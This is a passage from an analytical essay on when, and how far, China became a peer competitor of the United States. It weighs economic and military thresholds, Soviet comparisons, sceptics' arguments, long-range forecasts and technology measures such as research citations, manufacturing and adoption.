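| *Median great power* | *27* | *15* | *48* |
| **Year China passed it** | **1996** | **2011** | **Not yet** |

Total GDP puts China over the threshold in 1991, a date hardly anyone would accept. The Soviet Union collapsed and American dominance began that year, and China's output per person was about 4 per cent of the American level. The composite ratio removes most of the effect of China's large population. It puts China over the threshold in 2008 and level with the median great power in 2011, and 2010 fits well between those dates.

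The composite dates could be off by a year or two, because squaring GDP doubles any percentage error in it. If China's GDP was 10% higher than these estimates, China crossed the threshold in 2007 and passed the median in 2010. If its GDP was 10% lower, the dates are 2009 and 2013. Revisions of this size are normal for purchasing-power figures. The dates are also uncertain because Lind's thresholds rest on Maddison's estimates, which are not fully comparable with the IMF's.

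Military spending was the last measure to cross the threshold, in 2013. In 2010 China spent 16 per cent as much as the United States, which is above the usual range for middle powers but below the usual range for great powers. The figure rose to 22 per cent in 2012 and 26 per cent in 2013. Some of the rise came from American budget cuts, which reduced American spending from $752 billion in 2011 to $679 billion in 2013. Without those cuts, China would have reached 24 per cent in 2013, still just enough to cross the threshold that year.

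To move the crossing back to 2010, China would have needed to spend about 47 per cent more on its military that year than SIPRI estimates. Adjusting for lower Chinese wages and prices might account for much of that difference. But the thresholds come from budgets that were not adjusted in this way, and many earlier great powers also paid their conscripts very little. Adjusting only China's figure would therefore overstate its strength relative to those powers.

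The ratio of Chinese to American military spending has barely moved since 2015. China's budget rose by 56 per cent between 2015 and 2025, and the American budget rose by 51 per cent. The ratio peaked at 37 per cent in 2018. China's economy kept gaining on America's at purchasing power parity over the same years, so China could have afforded to close more of the gap in military spending if its leaders had chosen to.

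On these estimates, China's PPP GDP passed America's in 2016. Sources differ on the date because statisticians have revised the price comparisons several times. In the IMF's October 2015 figures, China was already 9 per cent ahead that year, which implies that it passed America around 2014. If "peer" means "equal", this is the earliest plausible date on an economic measure. At market exchange rates, China's GDP was still only 64 per cent of America's in 2025.

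### How far to trust the thresholds

Lind's range covers the middle half of past great powers, so a quarter of the comparisons fall below it. A state can therefore miss the threshold and still be on the list of great powers. In 1990, according to SIPRI, Britain and West Germany each spent about 12 per cent as much on their militaries as the United States, and France spent 11 per cent. All three are on the list for that year but fail the military test. The Soviet Union, at 67 per cent, is the only country apart from the United States that passes.

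The threshold therefore identifies states more like the two Cold War superpowers than the six great powers on the list. The date when China qualifies also depends on the comparison used. If Britain's position in 1990 is enough to make a state a great power, China reached that position in 2008, when it spent 13 per cent as much as the United States. But few people would have called Britain a peer competitor of the United States in 1990, even if it had been hostile.

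China is another awkward case on the list. Small and Singer counted it as a great power from 1950, but in 1990 it still failed both tests badly, with less than 1 per cent of American economic power on the composite ratio and 3 per cent of American military spending. Lind acknowledges that scholars disagree about this period. Jack Levy also counts China as a great power after 1950, while Kenneth Waltz, A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler leave it out, which fits Lind's measures better.

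Lind uses the list to set the thresholds, so if China did not belong on it, China's very low scores pulled the thresholds down and made them easier for China to pass later. Removing those scores would probably raise the bottom of the range only a little, because China accounts for at most five of the 76 economic comparisons, one for each decade from 1950 to 1990.

A larger problem is that the list includes some fairly weak great powers, such as Italy from 1860 and Austria until 1918. They took part in the wars and alliances of their time, but neither could have competed alone with Britain for long. Passing the 8 per cent threshold therefore shows that China had joined the great powers by about 2008, but not whether it could compete with the United States by itself, as a peer competitor must. The Soviet Union is a better benchmark because it competed with the United States by itself for four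 decades.

### China and the Soviet Union

Lind gives two figures for Soviet GDP at its peak, 44 and 37 per cent of the American level. The lower one is probably a slip that repeats her figure for GDP per person, which is also 37 per cent. The Soviet Union had nearly a fifth more people than the United States in 1970, so a GDP per person of 37 per cent implies a total of about 44 per cent. With that total, the Soviet composite ratio at its peak was about 16 per cent.

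| As % of the United States | Soviet Union | China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, PPP | 44 (peak) | 132 |
| GDP per person, PPP | 37 (peak) | 32 |
| GDP × GDP per person, PPP | 16 (peak) | 43 |
| Military spending | 67–79 (1987–1990) | 35 |

China passed the Soviet peak in total GDP in 2005 and in the composite ratio in about 2012. The average Chinese person is still slightly poorer, relative to the average American, than the average Soviet citizen was at the peak. The Soviet government made up for low incomes by concentrating money and talent on science and technology while ordinary people went without consumer goods.

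Military spending is the one measure on which Lind finds China clearly behind the Soviet Union. At the end of the Cold War, the Soviet Union spent at least two-thirds as much as the United States, though Western analysts found Soviet spending very hard to estimate. China spends about one-third as much as the United States. Measured against Soviet military spending, China had not become a peer by 2010 and has not become one since.

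Lind replies that the Soviet Union spent 12 to 14 per cent of its GDP on this, a burden she calls punishing, while China spends about 2 per cent or less. Her reply is strong. SIPRI puts the Chinese share at 1.7 per cent in 2025 and the American share at 3.1 per cent. If China spent the American share of GDP, its military budget would be about $610 billion, or 64 per cent of the American one, which is close to the Soviet figure for 1990. China could do this with a far smaller burden than the Soviet Union bore. But turning the money into ships, aircraft and trained crews would take years, and until then the Soviet comparison is better evidence of what China could build than of what it has.

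Spending is also an imperfect guide to what China's military can already do. Its air force has gone from flying MiG-21s, a Soviet design from the 1950s, to building its own stealth fighters. Its conventional ballistic missiles can hit targets throughout Asia, and only the United States has more satellites. Lind judges that the United States would have great difficulty bringing effective military force into East Asia during a war. But China has not fought a battle since 1979, and its forces have never carried out the kind of joint operation that an invasion of Taiwan would require. Chinese leaders worry about this lack of experience and call it "peace disease".

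Lind argues that China can be a peer of the United States even though its forces are mainly regional and American forces are spread all over the world, because Soviet forces were mainly regional too. The Soviet navy could not have won a battle between surface fleets in the Atlantic, and the Soviet air force could not have contested the skies over the Mediterranean. Outside its own region, Moscow competed through aid, ideology, propaganda and support for friendly governments. China uses many of the same methods. It trains foreign officials, sells surveillance systems to other governments and presents itself as a defender of national sovereignty against American interference.

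She also quotes the political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro, who argues that Chinese leaders deliberately looked for weapons that exploit American weaknesses, known in Chinese military writing as the "assassin's mace", instead of copying the American military. A country that does this can become dangerous while still spending much less than its rival, so a spending ratio will tend to date its emergence as a peer competitor too late.

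### Two great powers or more?

Lind's conclusion that the world is bipolar holds only if no third country has reached the same rank as the United States and China. In her 2023 data, only those two countries meet the threshold on every economic and military measure she uses. Germany and Japan have large enough economies, but Germany spent only 7 per cent as much as the United States on its armed forces, and Japan only 5 per cent. India is close to the economic thresholds but far below the one for military spending. Russia is at the low end of the range on the composite ratio and below it on both military measures, and Lind adds that it had failed to defeat Ukraine, which is not a great power.

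Russia has since moved closer to Lind's threshold for military spending, which is 23 per cent of the American level. According to SIPRI, Russia spent 12 per cent of the American level in 2023 and 20 per cent in 2025, when China spent less than twice as much as Russia. Much of Russia's spending goes on the war in Ukraine, and its economy is far smaller than China's. But if its spending passes the threshold, the number of soldiers would be the only measure keeping Russia off Lind's list.

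## Why do some scholars say that China is still not a peer?

Most scholars who deny that China is a peer accept that it has become the second most powerful country, but think it is still very far behind the United States. The Dartmouth political scientists Brooks and Wohlforth wrote in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-First Century* (2016) that China had risen above Germany, Japan and Russia but was "nowhere near a peer of the United States". Other sceptics reach the same conclusion through different arguments, and one can accept some of these and reject the rest.

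### The cost of a large population

Beckley thinks people believe China is overtaking the United States because they look at its total output and forget the cost of a large population. H-Diplo/ISSF's roundtable quotes him describing this cost as what countries pay "to police, protect and provide services for their people".

In his historical cases, the bigger country lost. Britain defeated China in the nineteenth-century Opium Wars, although China's economy was much larger. Russia had more people and more soldiers than Germany in 1914 but collapsed during the First World War, even though Germany was also fighting Britain and France. Japan had a fraction of China's population but occupied much of the country in the 1930s.

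Beckley also tested his measure on past conflicts, which reduces the risk that he chose only cases that suit his theory. The side with the higher score won 78 per cent of wars and 70 per cent of lesser disputes, slightly more often than with CINC. Guessing would be right about half the time, so most of this success comes from the stronger side usually winning, on either measure, and only a small part comes from counting net resources instead of gross ones.

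The test also can't show how far behind a country can be and still be a serious rival, because the prediction is equally correct whether the weaker side loses in a week or after four ruinous years. But a peer competitor is a state that could make the war long and ruinous. Lind uses Beckley's own formula and puts China at 36 per cent of the American level, more than twice the figure for a typical great power of the past. She and Beckley agree fairly closely about China's resources but disagree about how much a country needs to count as a peer.

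There is also little sign yet that the cost of supporting China's population has left Beijing short of money for weapons. China spends a smaller share of its GDP on the armed forces than the United States does. An ageing population could change this.

Shaw, who defends Beckley's measure, points out that the American navy was still operating in disputed parts of the South China Sea more than a decade after China had supposedly reached parity on CINC. This is good evidence against CINC but weaker evidence about how a war would go, because in peacetime a government may let foreign warships pass rather than fire on them.

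### Global reach

Brooks and Wohlforth distinguish a great power from a superpower, which can use many kinds of power anywhere in the world. They think the United States is the only superpower. They put China in its own category, between the United States and the ordinary great powers, because China might one day have the means to become a superpower.

Brooks and Wohlforth measure global reach using Barry Posen's idea of "command of the commons". The commons are the open sea and space, which no state owns, and the air above 15,000 feet. Countries own the airspace above their territory, but Posen includes it because few can keep American aircraft out at that height. Armed forces rely on all three to fight far from home. Brooks and Wohlforth counted the equipment needed to control them, including aircraft carriers, nuclear attack submarines, satellites, heavy drones and modern fighters. They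 also considered the foreign bases, transport ships and tanker aircraft that the rest need to operate at a distance. Using data from 2013 and 2014, they concluded that the American lead was even larger than the gap in military budgets.

These scholars expect China to need decades to close the military gap, because ships, bases and experienced crews build up over many years of spending. China's military budget was 7 per cent of America's in 2000 and has been about a third since 2015. If China spends a third as much every year for decades, it will end up with roughly a third of what the United States has, or somewhat more because its wages and prices are lower. In about 2014, China spent perhaps $6 billion a year on military research, while the United States spent almost $79 billion.

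Brooks and Wohlforth argue that if China decided to spend more, as earlier rising powers did, the money would turn into military power more slowly than it did for them. In the middle of the twentieth century, a country could catch up by putting steel and labour into its arms industry. Modern weapons also require advanced technology, and China started much further behind the leader in technology than past challengers did. It earned less than $1 billion a year from licensing its technology to foreigners, while the United States earned $105 billion.

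These figures are more than ten years old, and some were changing quickly even then. Chinese spending on research and development rose from $25 billion in 2000 to more than $200 billion in 2011. Brooks and Wohlforth played down this increase because spending is an input, and results had not yet followed. But research takes years to produce results, so their figures can't show how large the gap is today.

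They also argue, less convincingly, that GDP overstates China's economic strength. One of their examples is the iPhone. Each one sold in the United States added at least $229 to the American trade deficit with China, though Chinese workers received $10 or less in wages for making it. This shows that trade figures exaggerate China's role, but GDP counts only the value that a country adds, so the imported parts don't inflate it. Their point about pollution is stronger. A Chinese government estimate put the damage in 2004 at about 3 per cent of GDP, and other estimates were much higher. Subtracting this damage lowers the value of what China produced, but it lowers the growth rate only if the damage is increasing relative to output.

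Brooks and Wohlforth repeated their case for a wider audience in *The Once and Future Superpower* (2016) and returned to it in 2023. A critic writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees that the United States is still the most powerful country. But Brooks and Wohlforth also accept that China is the only other plausible great power, and the critic thinks their own indicators show that the unipolar period is over.

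Their argument that China cannot do what the United States does around the world is strong, but it applies much less to a war near China. Posen's definition of the commons leaves out coastal waters, and Brooks and Wohlforth note that American command of the air does not extend over countries with the best air defences. The United States could therefore have complete command of the commons and still struggle in the Taiwan Strait.

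### Weapons that are hard to copy

Chinese hackers have stolen a great deal of information about American weapons, but Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018/19) that copying those weapons saves China much less time than people assume.

Economists have long thought that latecomers have an advantage because they can copy an invention without paying for the failed attempts behind it. Gilli and Gilli think this advantage has shrunk as weapons have become more complex. A modern fighter has a huge number of interacting parts, and small errors in one can ruin the performance of the whole aircraft. Much of the knowledge needed to avoid such errors lies in engineers' experience and firms' routines, so stolen blueprints don't contain it. A country needs a very advanced arms industry before it can make good use of what it steals.

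Some scholars compare China's attempt to catch up with an earlier one by Germany. Before the First World War, Germany quickly matched the *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that had made all earlier ones obsolete. China has found it much harder to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter, despite its cyber espionage and easy access to foreign technology. Its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service more than a decade after the F-22, and Chinese firms struggled for years to build a suitable engine for it.

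Lind sees the same aircraft as evidence of fast progress, since China's air force was flying copies of a 1950s Soviet design not long before. Both descriptions are accurate, because China has improved very quickly by its own past standards but took a long time to approach the best American aircraft.

The argument also weakens as China's industry advances. Gilli and Gilli say that a country needs an advanced industrial base to copy advanced weapons, and China has been building one. China also doesn't need to copy every weapon. Missiles that can crater a runway are much easier to build than stealth fighters, and if they work, the fighters on that runway may not be able to take off.

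### Has Chinese power peaked?

Hal Brands and Michael Beckley think China may be close to the height of its power and will soon decline. Its workforce is shrinking, its local governments and property companies are deep in debt, and its growth has slowed.

Some scholars who think China is declining do not find its decline reassuring. Foreign Policy's *China Is a Declining Power* (2021) sets out their theory of a "peaking power trap", in which a country that has risen fast and expects to decline is tempted to grab what it can while it is still strong. Beckley's *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* argues that government stimulus no longer does much for China's economy and that its leaders consider reform too risky. They have instead tightened control at home and tried to secure privileged economic zones abroad. Beckley expects slower growth to make China a weaker rival in the long run but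 a more dangerous one in the near future.

The population figures support their premise. China's statistics bureau reported in January 2026 that the population had fallen by 3.4 million in 2025, the fourth yearly fall in a row, with only 7.9 million births. A decline of about a quarter of one per cent is too small on its own to stop the economy growing. The shrinking workforce will matter more as larger generations retire, though the government has begun to raise the country's low retirement age.

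Officially, China's economy grew by 5 per cent in 2025, about half the rate of the 2000s but still faster than the American economy. Some analysts don't believe the official figures. The Rhodium Group, an American research firm, estimated that growth in 2024 was 2.4 to 2.8 per cent, compared with the official 5 per cent. If that estimate is right, China was no longer gaining on the United States that year.

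Whether China has peaked relative to the United States also depends on how one converts its GDP. At market exchange rates, its economy reached about three-quarters of the American level in 2021, the year Brands and Beckley published their article, and fell to 64 per cent by 2025. At purchasing power parity, it rose from 120 to 132 per cent of the American level between 2020 and 2025. The market-rate figure fell largely because American prices rose quickly while Chinese prices hardly rose, and because the Chinese currency lost value against the dollar. These changes reduced what China's money could buy abroad without making its shipyards less productive. The forecast of a peak has therefore done well at market exchange rates but badly at purchasing power parity, which better reflects what China can build at home.

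Lind accepts most of the economic problems but doesn't think they change China's rank. All fast-growing economies slow down once they reach middle income, and she expects China's growth to settle at 1 to 2 per cent a year if things go well. Japan and South Korea also had ageing populations and financial crises, and are now among the richest countries. Even if China gets stuck at middle income, it could still be a dangerous rival, as the Soviet Union was without ever becoming a high-income country. For China to stop being a great power, its economy would have to shrink a lot relative to America's, which would take a very long time through slow growth alone.

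### Strong near home, weaker far away

The main reply to all the sceptics is that states have often competed with a far stronger leading power. Lind quotes Joshua Shifrinson, a scholar of rising and declining powers: "Throughout history, great powers have never been thought of as quantitative peers." That China trails the United States in many ways therefore doesn't show that it can't sustain a serious competition.

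But the reply does not settle where China can compete. RAND's *U.S.-China Military Scorecard* (2015), by Eric Heginbotham and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to compare the two militaries by place. It examines two possible wars, one over Taiwan and one over the Spratly Islands, which are much further from the Chinese mainland. For each war, it compares the two sides in areas such as air combat, attacks on ships and attacks on air bases, in 1996, 2003, 2010 and, as a projection, 2017.

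China gained ground in most areas, and it did better over Taiwan than over the Spratlys, largely because of geography. China has dozens of air bases within fighter range of Taiwan, while the United States has very few and depends heavily on Kadena, on the Japanese island of Okinawa. Heginbotham and colleagues estimated that a fairly small number of accurate missiles could close Kadena for several critical days at the start of a war, and that heavier attacks could close a base for weeks. American submarines and aircraft could still do great damage to an invasion fleet. They concluded that China was not close to matching American military power overall, but could challenge the United States near the Chinese coast without matching it. They expected "a progressively receding frontier of U.S. dominance" in Asia.

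China has become stronger since then. In its annual report on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, the Pentagon wrote that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The Pentagon was describing China's goal, not predicting that China would win. It also estimated in the report that China had a little over 600 nuclear warheads and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. Lind counts China among the world's three leading nuclear states, whereas a few decades ago its leaders could hardly be sure that any of their weapons would survive a first strike.

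The sceptics have a stronger case further from China, which could not fight a large war in the Persian Gulf or the Atlantic. China's navy has the most ships in the world, but the American fleet has a greater total tonnage because it has many more large ships built for distant operations. Lind is mistaken in calling China's navy the largest by tonnage. At the end of 2025 China had three aircraft carriers and the United States had eleven. The Pentagon expects China to have nine by 2035, but carriers need ports and supply ships. China has only one acknowledged military base abroad, in Djibouti, and access to a naval base in Cambodia.

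China can compete with the United States worldwide in trade and diplomacy. Moyer and colleagues, for example, count slightly more Chinese embassies than American ones. But in a conventional war, China could compete with the United States only in its own region.

This limit matters less than it may seem because the region includes Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which are rich and depend on American protection. China can keep most of its forces there, while the United States has to divide its own between Asia, Europe and the Middle East and bring many of them across the Pacific. A rival much weaker overall can therefore come close to matching the American forces that would actually arrive.

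### Will China overtake the United States?

Moyer and colleagues disagree with the sceptics about the long run. They used International Futures, a computer model of 186 countries, to forecast their DiME Index of diplomatic, military and economic strength. In the forecast they consider most likely, China passes the United States in the early 2040s:

| Share of world capabilities (%) | 2021 | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 |
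|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8.5 | 11.4 | 13.9 | 15.6 | 16.5 |
| United States | 18.2 | 16.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 | 12.6 |

Moyer and colleagues also ran 28 variations of their main forecast, changing economic growth, military spending, trade, birth rates, nuclear weapons or the number of embassies, or all of these together. Counting the main forecast, China overtakes the United States before 2060 in 26 of the 29 scenarios, most often in the early 2040s and in one scenario as soon as the early 2030s. They conclude that a Chinese lead is "extremely likely".

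The count of 26 out of 29 makes the result look more certain than it is, because most of the variations hardly affect the outcome. Adding or removing embassies makes no difference, and higher birth rates add at most 0.4 percentage points to China's share by 2060. Economic growth matters far more. China's economy grows more slowly or the American economy grows faster in only four scenarios, and in three of them the United States is still ahead in 2060.

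China's growth lead over the United States has so far been smaller than forecast. In the main forecast, China grows by 5.7 per cent a year in the 2020s and the United States by 1.1 per cent, a difference of 4.6 percentage points. The change in the PPP ratio since 2020 implies a difference of only about 2 points. Even the slow Chinese growth scenario, one of three in which China never takes the lead, has a difference of 3.2 points. China has also built up its nuclear weapons faster than the forecast allowed for, but this raises its score too little to offset the slower growth. Five years is a short time, and the American economy may not keep growing so quickly, but the early 2040s now look too early for China to take the lead.

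Lind expects China to grow by 1 to 2 per cent a year. That is slower than in the scenarios where weak Chinese growth keeps the United States ahead, in which China still grows by an average of just over 3 per cent a year until 2040. If she is right, China will probably not overtake the United States by 2060, though it could remain strong enough throughout to fight a serious war in East Asia.

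## How far has China caught up in technology?

China now publishes more highly cited research than the United States in nearly every major field of technology, and it manufactures far more goods. Most of this progress came after 2010. But China still depends on foreign firms for some of the products that are hardest to make, such as jet engines for airliners. Scholars also disagree about how widely Chinese businesses use the technology already available to them.

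A country can be good at research, production or adoption and still be poor at the others, but writers often don't distinguish between the three. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite while most of its factories used equipment well behind the West's.

### Research

The best-known comparison of national research is the Critical Technology Tracker of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. It covers 74 technologies, including batteries, radar and genetic engineering, and ranks countries by the number of influential papers they publish on each.

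ASPI's *Methodology* (2024) explains the count. For each technology, the researchers collect papers from the Web of Science, a large database of academic publications, and keep the most-cited 10 per cent. They compare each paper only with others from the same year, because older papers have had more time to collect citations. They divide the credit for each paper equally among its authors. Each author of a five-author paper gets 20 per cent, and if an author lists two institutions, each institution gets 10 per cent. A country's score is the sum of these credits, so a paper with one American author out of fifty adds only a fiftieth of a paper to the United States' score.

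On this count, the two countries have almost exactly changed places in twenty years:

| Years of publication | Technologies tracked | China leads | US leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2007 | 64 | 3 | 60 |
| 2019–2023 | 64 | 57 | 7 |
| 2020–2024 | 74 | 66 | 8 |
| 2021–2025 | 74 | 69 | 5 |

The figures for the first two periods come from ASPI's *Our Reports* (2024). The latest come from an article on the institute's own website, The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (March 2026), which also reported a "high" risk of Chinese monopoly in 41 technologies. ASPI gives this rating when the leading country publishes at least three times as much influential research as the next and has at least eight of the ten best institutions. "Monopoly" is a strong word for this lead, because engineers in any country can read published papers.

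Citation counts are also a poor measure of what a country can build. Wong Leung, Robin and Cave (2024) point out in *ASPI's two-decade Critical Technology Tracker* that Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips but ranks only seventh in recent research on designing and making them. It ranked third in 2003–2007, and its industry still benefits from that earlier work. China, by contrast, sometimes publishes a great deal in a field because it is behind and trying to catch up.

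Some of the most valuable research never appears in journals because companies keep it confidential or governments classify it, especially in military fields. American published output in several of these fields peaked earlier than China's, and Wong Leung and colleagues think this may be partly because American work moved into secret programmes first. Chinese companies publish little influential research. In advanced radio communication, China produced 30 per cent of the influential papers in 2023, but its highest-placed company, Huawei, ranks 58th in the world.

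The headline total also counts every technology equally. Between 2003 and 2023, the researchers found about 126,000 influential papers on nanoscale materials but only 348 on space launch. A lead in space launch research can therefore rest on a few papers a year. China leads in that research, but the United States puts far more into orbit.

The United States does better in ASPI's data on people. It employs the largest share of the researchers behind the most cited 1 per cent of papers, with China and the European Union close together in second place, according to The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2025). But the data cover only researchers with a public profile in an international register, so they understate China's share if its scientists use the register less than others do.

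None of these objections would explain away a rise from 3 technologies to 69. Chinese research has improved enormously, but ASPI presents the count only as a sign of what a country intends and may be able to do later, not as a measure of its present technology.

### Production

According to World Bank figures, China and the United States each accounted for a little under a fifth of world manufacturing output in 2010, when China took first place by most counts. By 2023 China's share was close to 29 per cent and America's about 17 per cent. These are shares of value added, so imported parts don't inflate them. But they count a dollar of furniture the same as a dollar of aircraft engines, so a country can have a very large share without making the most advanced products.

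China leads in batteries, among other advanced products. In the 1980s, American and Japanese researchers did the work that led to the lithium-ion battery, but by 2022 China accounted for 77 per cent of world battery production. Two Chinese companies, CATL and BYD, make half of the world's electric-vehicle batteries.

China's research and production rose together in this industry. In 2003 the United States produced 30 per cent of the most cited battery research and China 10 per cent. American researchers kept pace until 2012, but by 2023 China produced 75 per cent and the United States 5 per cent. Good research was only part of the reason for China's success, which Wong Leung and colleagues trace to a government decision, more than twenty years ago, to become a world leader in electric vehicles. In 2007 Beijing appointed Wan Gang, an engineer who had worked for Audi, as science minister. Between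 2009 and 2022 it reportedly spent $29 billion on subsidies and tax breaks for electric vehicle makers.

China's lead in jet engine research is equally striking, but it does not lead in making the engines. It published about 70 per cent of the world's influential papers on advanced aircraft engines in 2023, and all ten leading institutions are Chinese. Its new airliner, the C919, uses engines made by a joint venture between GE of the United States and Safran of France. The institution with the most influential engine research belongs to the Chinese military, which wants to catch up with American aircraft.

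Patent data suggest that research turns into industrial strength slowly in this field. China overtook the United States in influential engine papers in 2011, but American applicants filed more engine patents each year until 2019, and the United States had the larger stock of active patents until 2021. China led on both patent measures by 2022, though patented technology needs further development before airlines will trust an engine that uses it.

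China also trails in the machines that make chips. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only manufacturer of the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. In 2023 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC used older machines to make a 7-nanometre chip for a Huawei phone, repeating the circuit-printing step four times. This was impressive engineering, but the leading manufacturers were by then preparing to make 2-nanometre chips.

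In May 2015 the Chinese government launched Made in China 2025, a plan to move its manufacturers into more advanced products in ten industries, including batteries, aircraft and chips. One goal was for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 per cent of core components and key materials by 2025. Bloomberg judged in *US Efforts to Contain Xi's Push for Tech Supremacy Are Faltering* (2024) that China led the world in five of 13 important technologies, including electric vehicles and solar panels, and was catching up fast in seven others.

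By that standard the plan has largely worked, but it is hard to know how much of the progress it caused. China's electric vehicle policy began years before the plan, and China had passed the United States in battery research by 2013 and in solar research by 2014. China still depends on foreign suppliers in the industries where it had no comparable head start and so most needed the plan to succeed.

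### Adoption: Jeffrey Ding's theory

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that technology has changed the balance of economic power mainly through wide adoption, and that the country that invents something first often gains less than the one that uses it best. He therefore thinks most comparisons of technological power measure the wrong thing.

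Ding's theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer. These keep improving, have uses in many industries, and become more valuable when combined with other inventions. They also spread slowly, because each industry has to work out how to use them. A factory owner who buys electric motors, for example, gains little until someone redesigns the factory around them. This work takes many ordinary engineers, and he thinks the decisive advantage comes from training them. The country that trains them best raises productivity across its economy and, over several decades, pulls ahead of its rivals.

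The older view is that a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries. Ding tests the two explanations on past industrial revolutions, which the reviewers in Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, describe in some detail:

- Britain led the First Industrial Revolution because machinery spread through many of its industries. Mechanics' institutes gave evening lectures to working people, and associations put engineers in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs.
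- Germany had the most celebrated chemists of the late nineteenth century. The United States nevertheless became the leading economy, largely because its manufacturers adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another.
- Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and the older theory implies that Japan should have overtaken the United States. But American businesses put computers to much wider use, especially in services, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

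Ding uses the Soviet Union to warn that observers easily mistake invention for strength. By 1970 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its output on research than any other country and produced about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024) cites a comparison of countries across nine areas of technology, in which the Soviet Union came first at pioneering innovations and last at spreading them through the economy. In 1969 the CIA found no major branch of Soviet industry where the average technology in use matched that of the United States or Western Europe. Soviet productivity growth slowed sharply in the 1970s.

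Ding believes China has the same weakness, which he calls a "diffusion deficit". His main evidence is an index of access to and use of information technology from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, which ranks China 83rd and the United States 16th. He adds that Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt industrial robots, smart sensors and industrial software, and that universities and companies exchange too little knowledge. High-speed rail and mobile payments have spread very quickly in China, but he regards these as exceptions.

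### Is the deficit closing?

The ranking of 83rd is weaker evidence than it looks. The agency stopped ranking countries after the index's 2017 edition, so the figure almost certainly describes China in the mid-2010s. The index also relied heavily on national averages, such as the share of households with a computer, which are a poor guide to the technology used in factories in Shanghai or Shenzhen.

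More recent figures, however, show China far ahead of the United States in installing industrial robots. According to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, Chinese factories installed about 15,000 in 2010, roughly as many as American ones. In 2024 they installed about 295,000, or 54 per cent of the world total, while American factories installed about 34,000. Chinese factories thus installed nearly nine times as many robots as American ones, although China's manufacturing sector was less than twice as large by value.

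China also has more than 100 million manufacturing workers, compared with about 13 million in the United States, so the two countries installed robots at about the same rate per worker in 2024. Chinese manufacturers are no longer slow to adopt robots, but they have not clearly overtaken American manufacturers.

Ding could answer that Japan led the world in industrial robots in the 1980s and still fell behind, because its banks, shops and offices made poor use of computers. This is a good answer, since services account for more than half of the Chinese economy. Electric vehicles have also spread quickly in China, where nearly half of new car buyers chose one in 2024, against about one in ten in the United States, but like mobile payments they are mainly a consumer success. Robot and car sales can't show that the deficit has closed, because that would take evidence that ordinary Chinese firms,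 including small ones and service companies, now use software and other digital tools about as well as American firms do.

David Kang, one of the reviewers, cites a figure from Ding's own book that is harder to reconcile with its argument. Between 1978 and 2007, 78 per cent of China's growth came from total factor productivity, meaning more output from the same labour and capital. A country that started so far behind could hardly have done this without absorbing much foreign technology. But the period ends in 2007, and catching up from a very low level is easier than adopting the newest methods as fast as the leader does.

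Kang also doubts that Japan is a useful precedent. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it would have needed much higher output per person to match America's total output. China has over four times America's population, so it needs only about a quarter of America's output per person. Ding replies that Beckley's measure, GDP times GDP per person, is a better guide to power than population. In the early 1990s Japan reached 71 per cent of American GDP and 85 per cent of American GDP per person, or about 60 per cent of the American score on Beckley's measure. Ding puts China's GDP today at 65 per cent of America's, which gives China only about 10 per cent of the American score at market exchange rates.

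This reply answers Kang, but it also shows a limit of Ding's theory. On the measure Ding prefers, Japan came much closer to the United States than China has, yet America's military rival was the Soviet Union, which had a severe diffusion deficit. The theory is about which country leads the world economy in the long run, and a peer competitor need not do that. Ding (2023) told a US congressional commission that his argument applies less to other ways countries turn science into influence, such as prestige, where it may be right to focus on who invents things first. It probably also applies less to advanced weapons, because only the armed forces have to adopt them.

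Daniel Drezner, another reviewer, objects that the theory explains the past better than it guides the present. Nobody can be sure in advance which inventions will become general-purpose technologies, and their benefits can take decades to arrive. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity did not boom until the following decade. Similarly, disappointing Chinese productivity today would not prove that China is failing to spread its newest technologies.

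### Was 2010 a turning point?

In manufacturing volume it was, since China and the United States were about level that year and China has pulled steadily ahead since. In research, 2010 is too early. Wong Leung and colleagues give the year when China's yearly output of influential papers overtook America's for 52 of their 64 technologies. Grouped by date, the crossings look like this:

| Period | Technologies in which China overtook the US |
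|---|---|
| By 2010 | 4 |
| 2011–2012 | 5 |
| 2013–2016 | 25 |
| 2017–2021 | 18 |

The median year is 2015. The four early cases were supercapacitors (devices that store and release electricity very quickly), coatings, smart materials and nanoscale materials. Radar and satellite navigation followed in 2015, and chip design and manufacture only in 2021. In 2003, American researchers had published 35 times as many influential papers on chips as Chinese researchers had. The dates are approximate because they come from five-year averages, but an error of a year or two would not move most of them back to 2010.

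China has not caught up in all advanced products at the same time. It pulled away from the United States in battery research after 2012 and then came to dominate in batteries, but it has not caught up in airliner engines. China was clearly behind in using technology across its economy in 2010, and it probably still is outside its factories.

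## How close is China to the United States in advanced AI?

In mid-2026, the best Chinese AI models were about six to eight months behind the best American ones on most independent tests of general ability, and the gap has probably widened a little since. The American lead in chips and computing power is much larger, so Chinese developers have stayed fairly close with far fewer resources.

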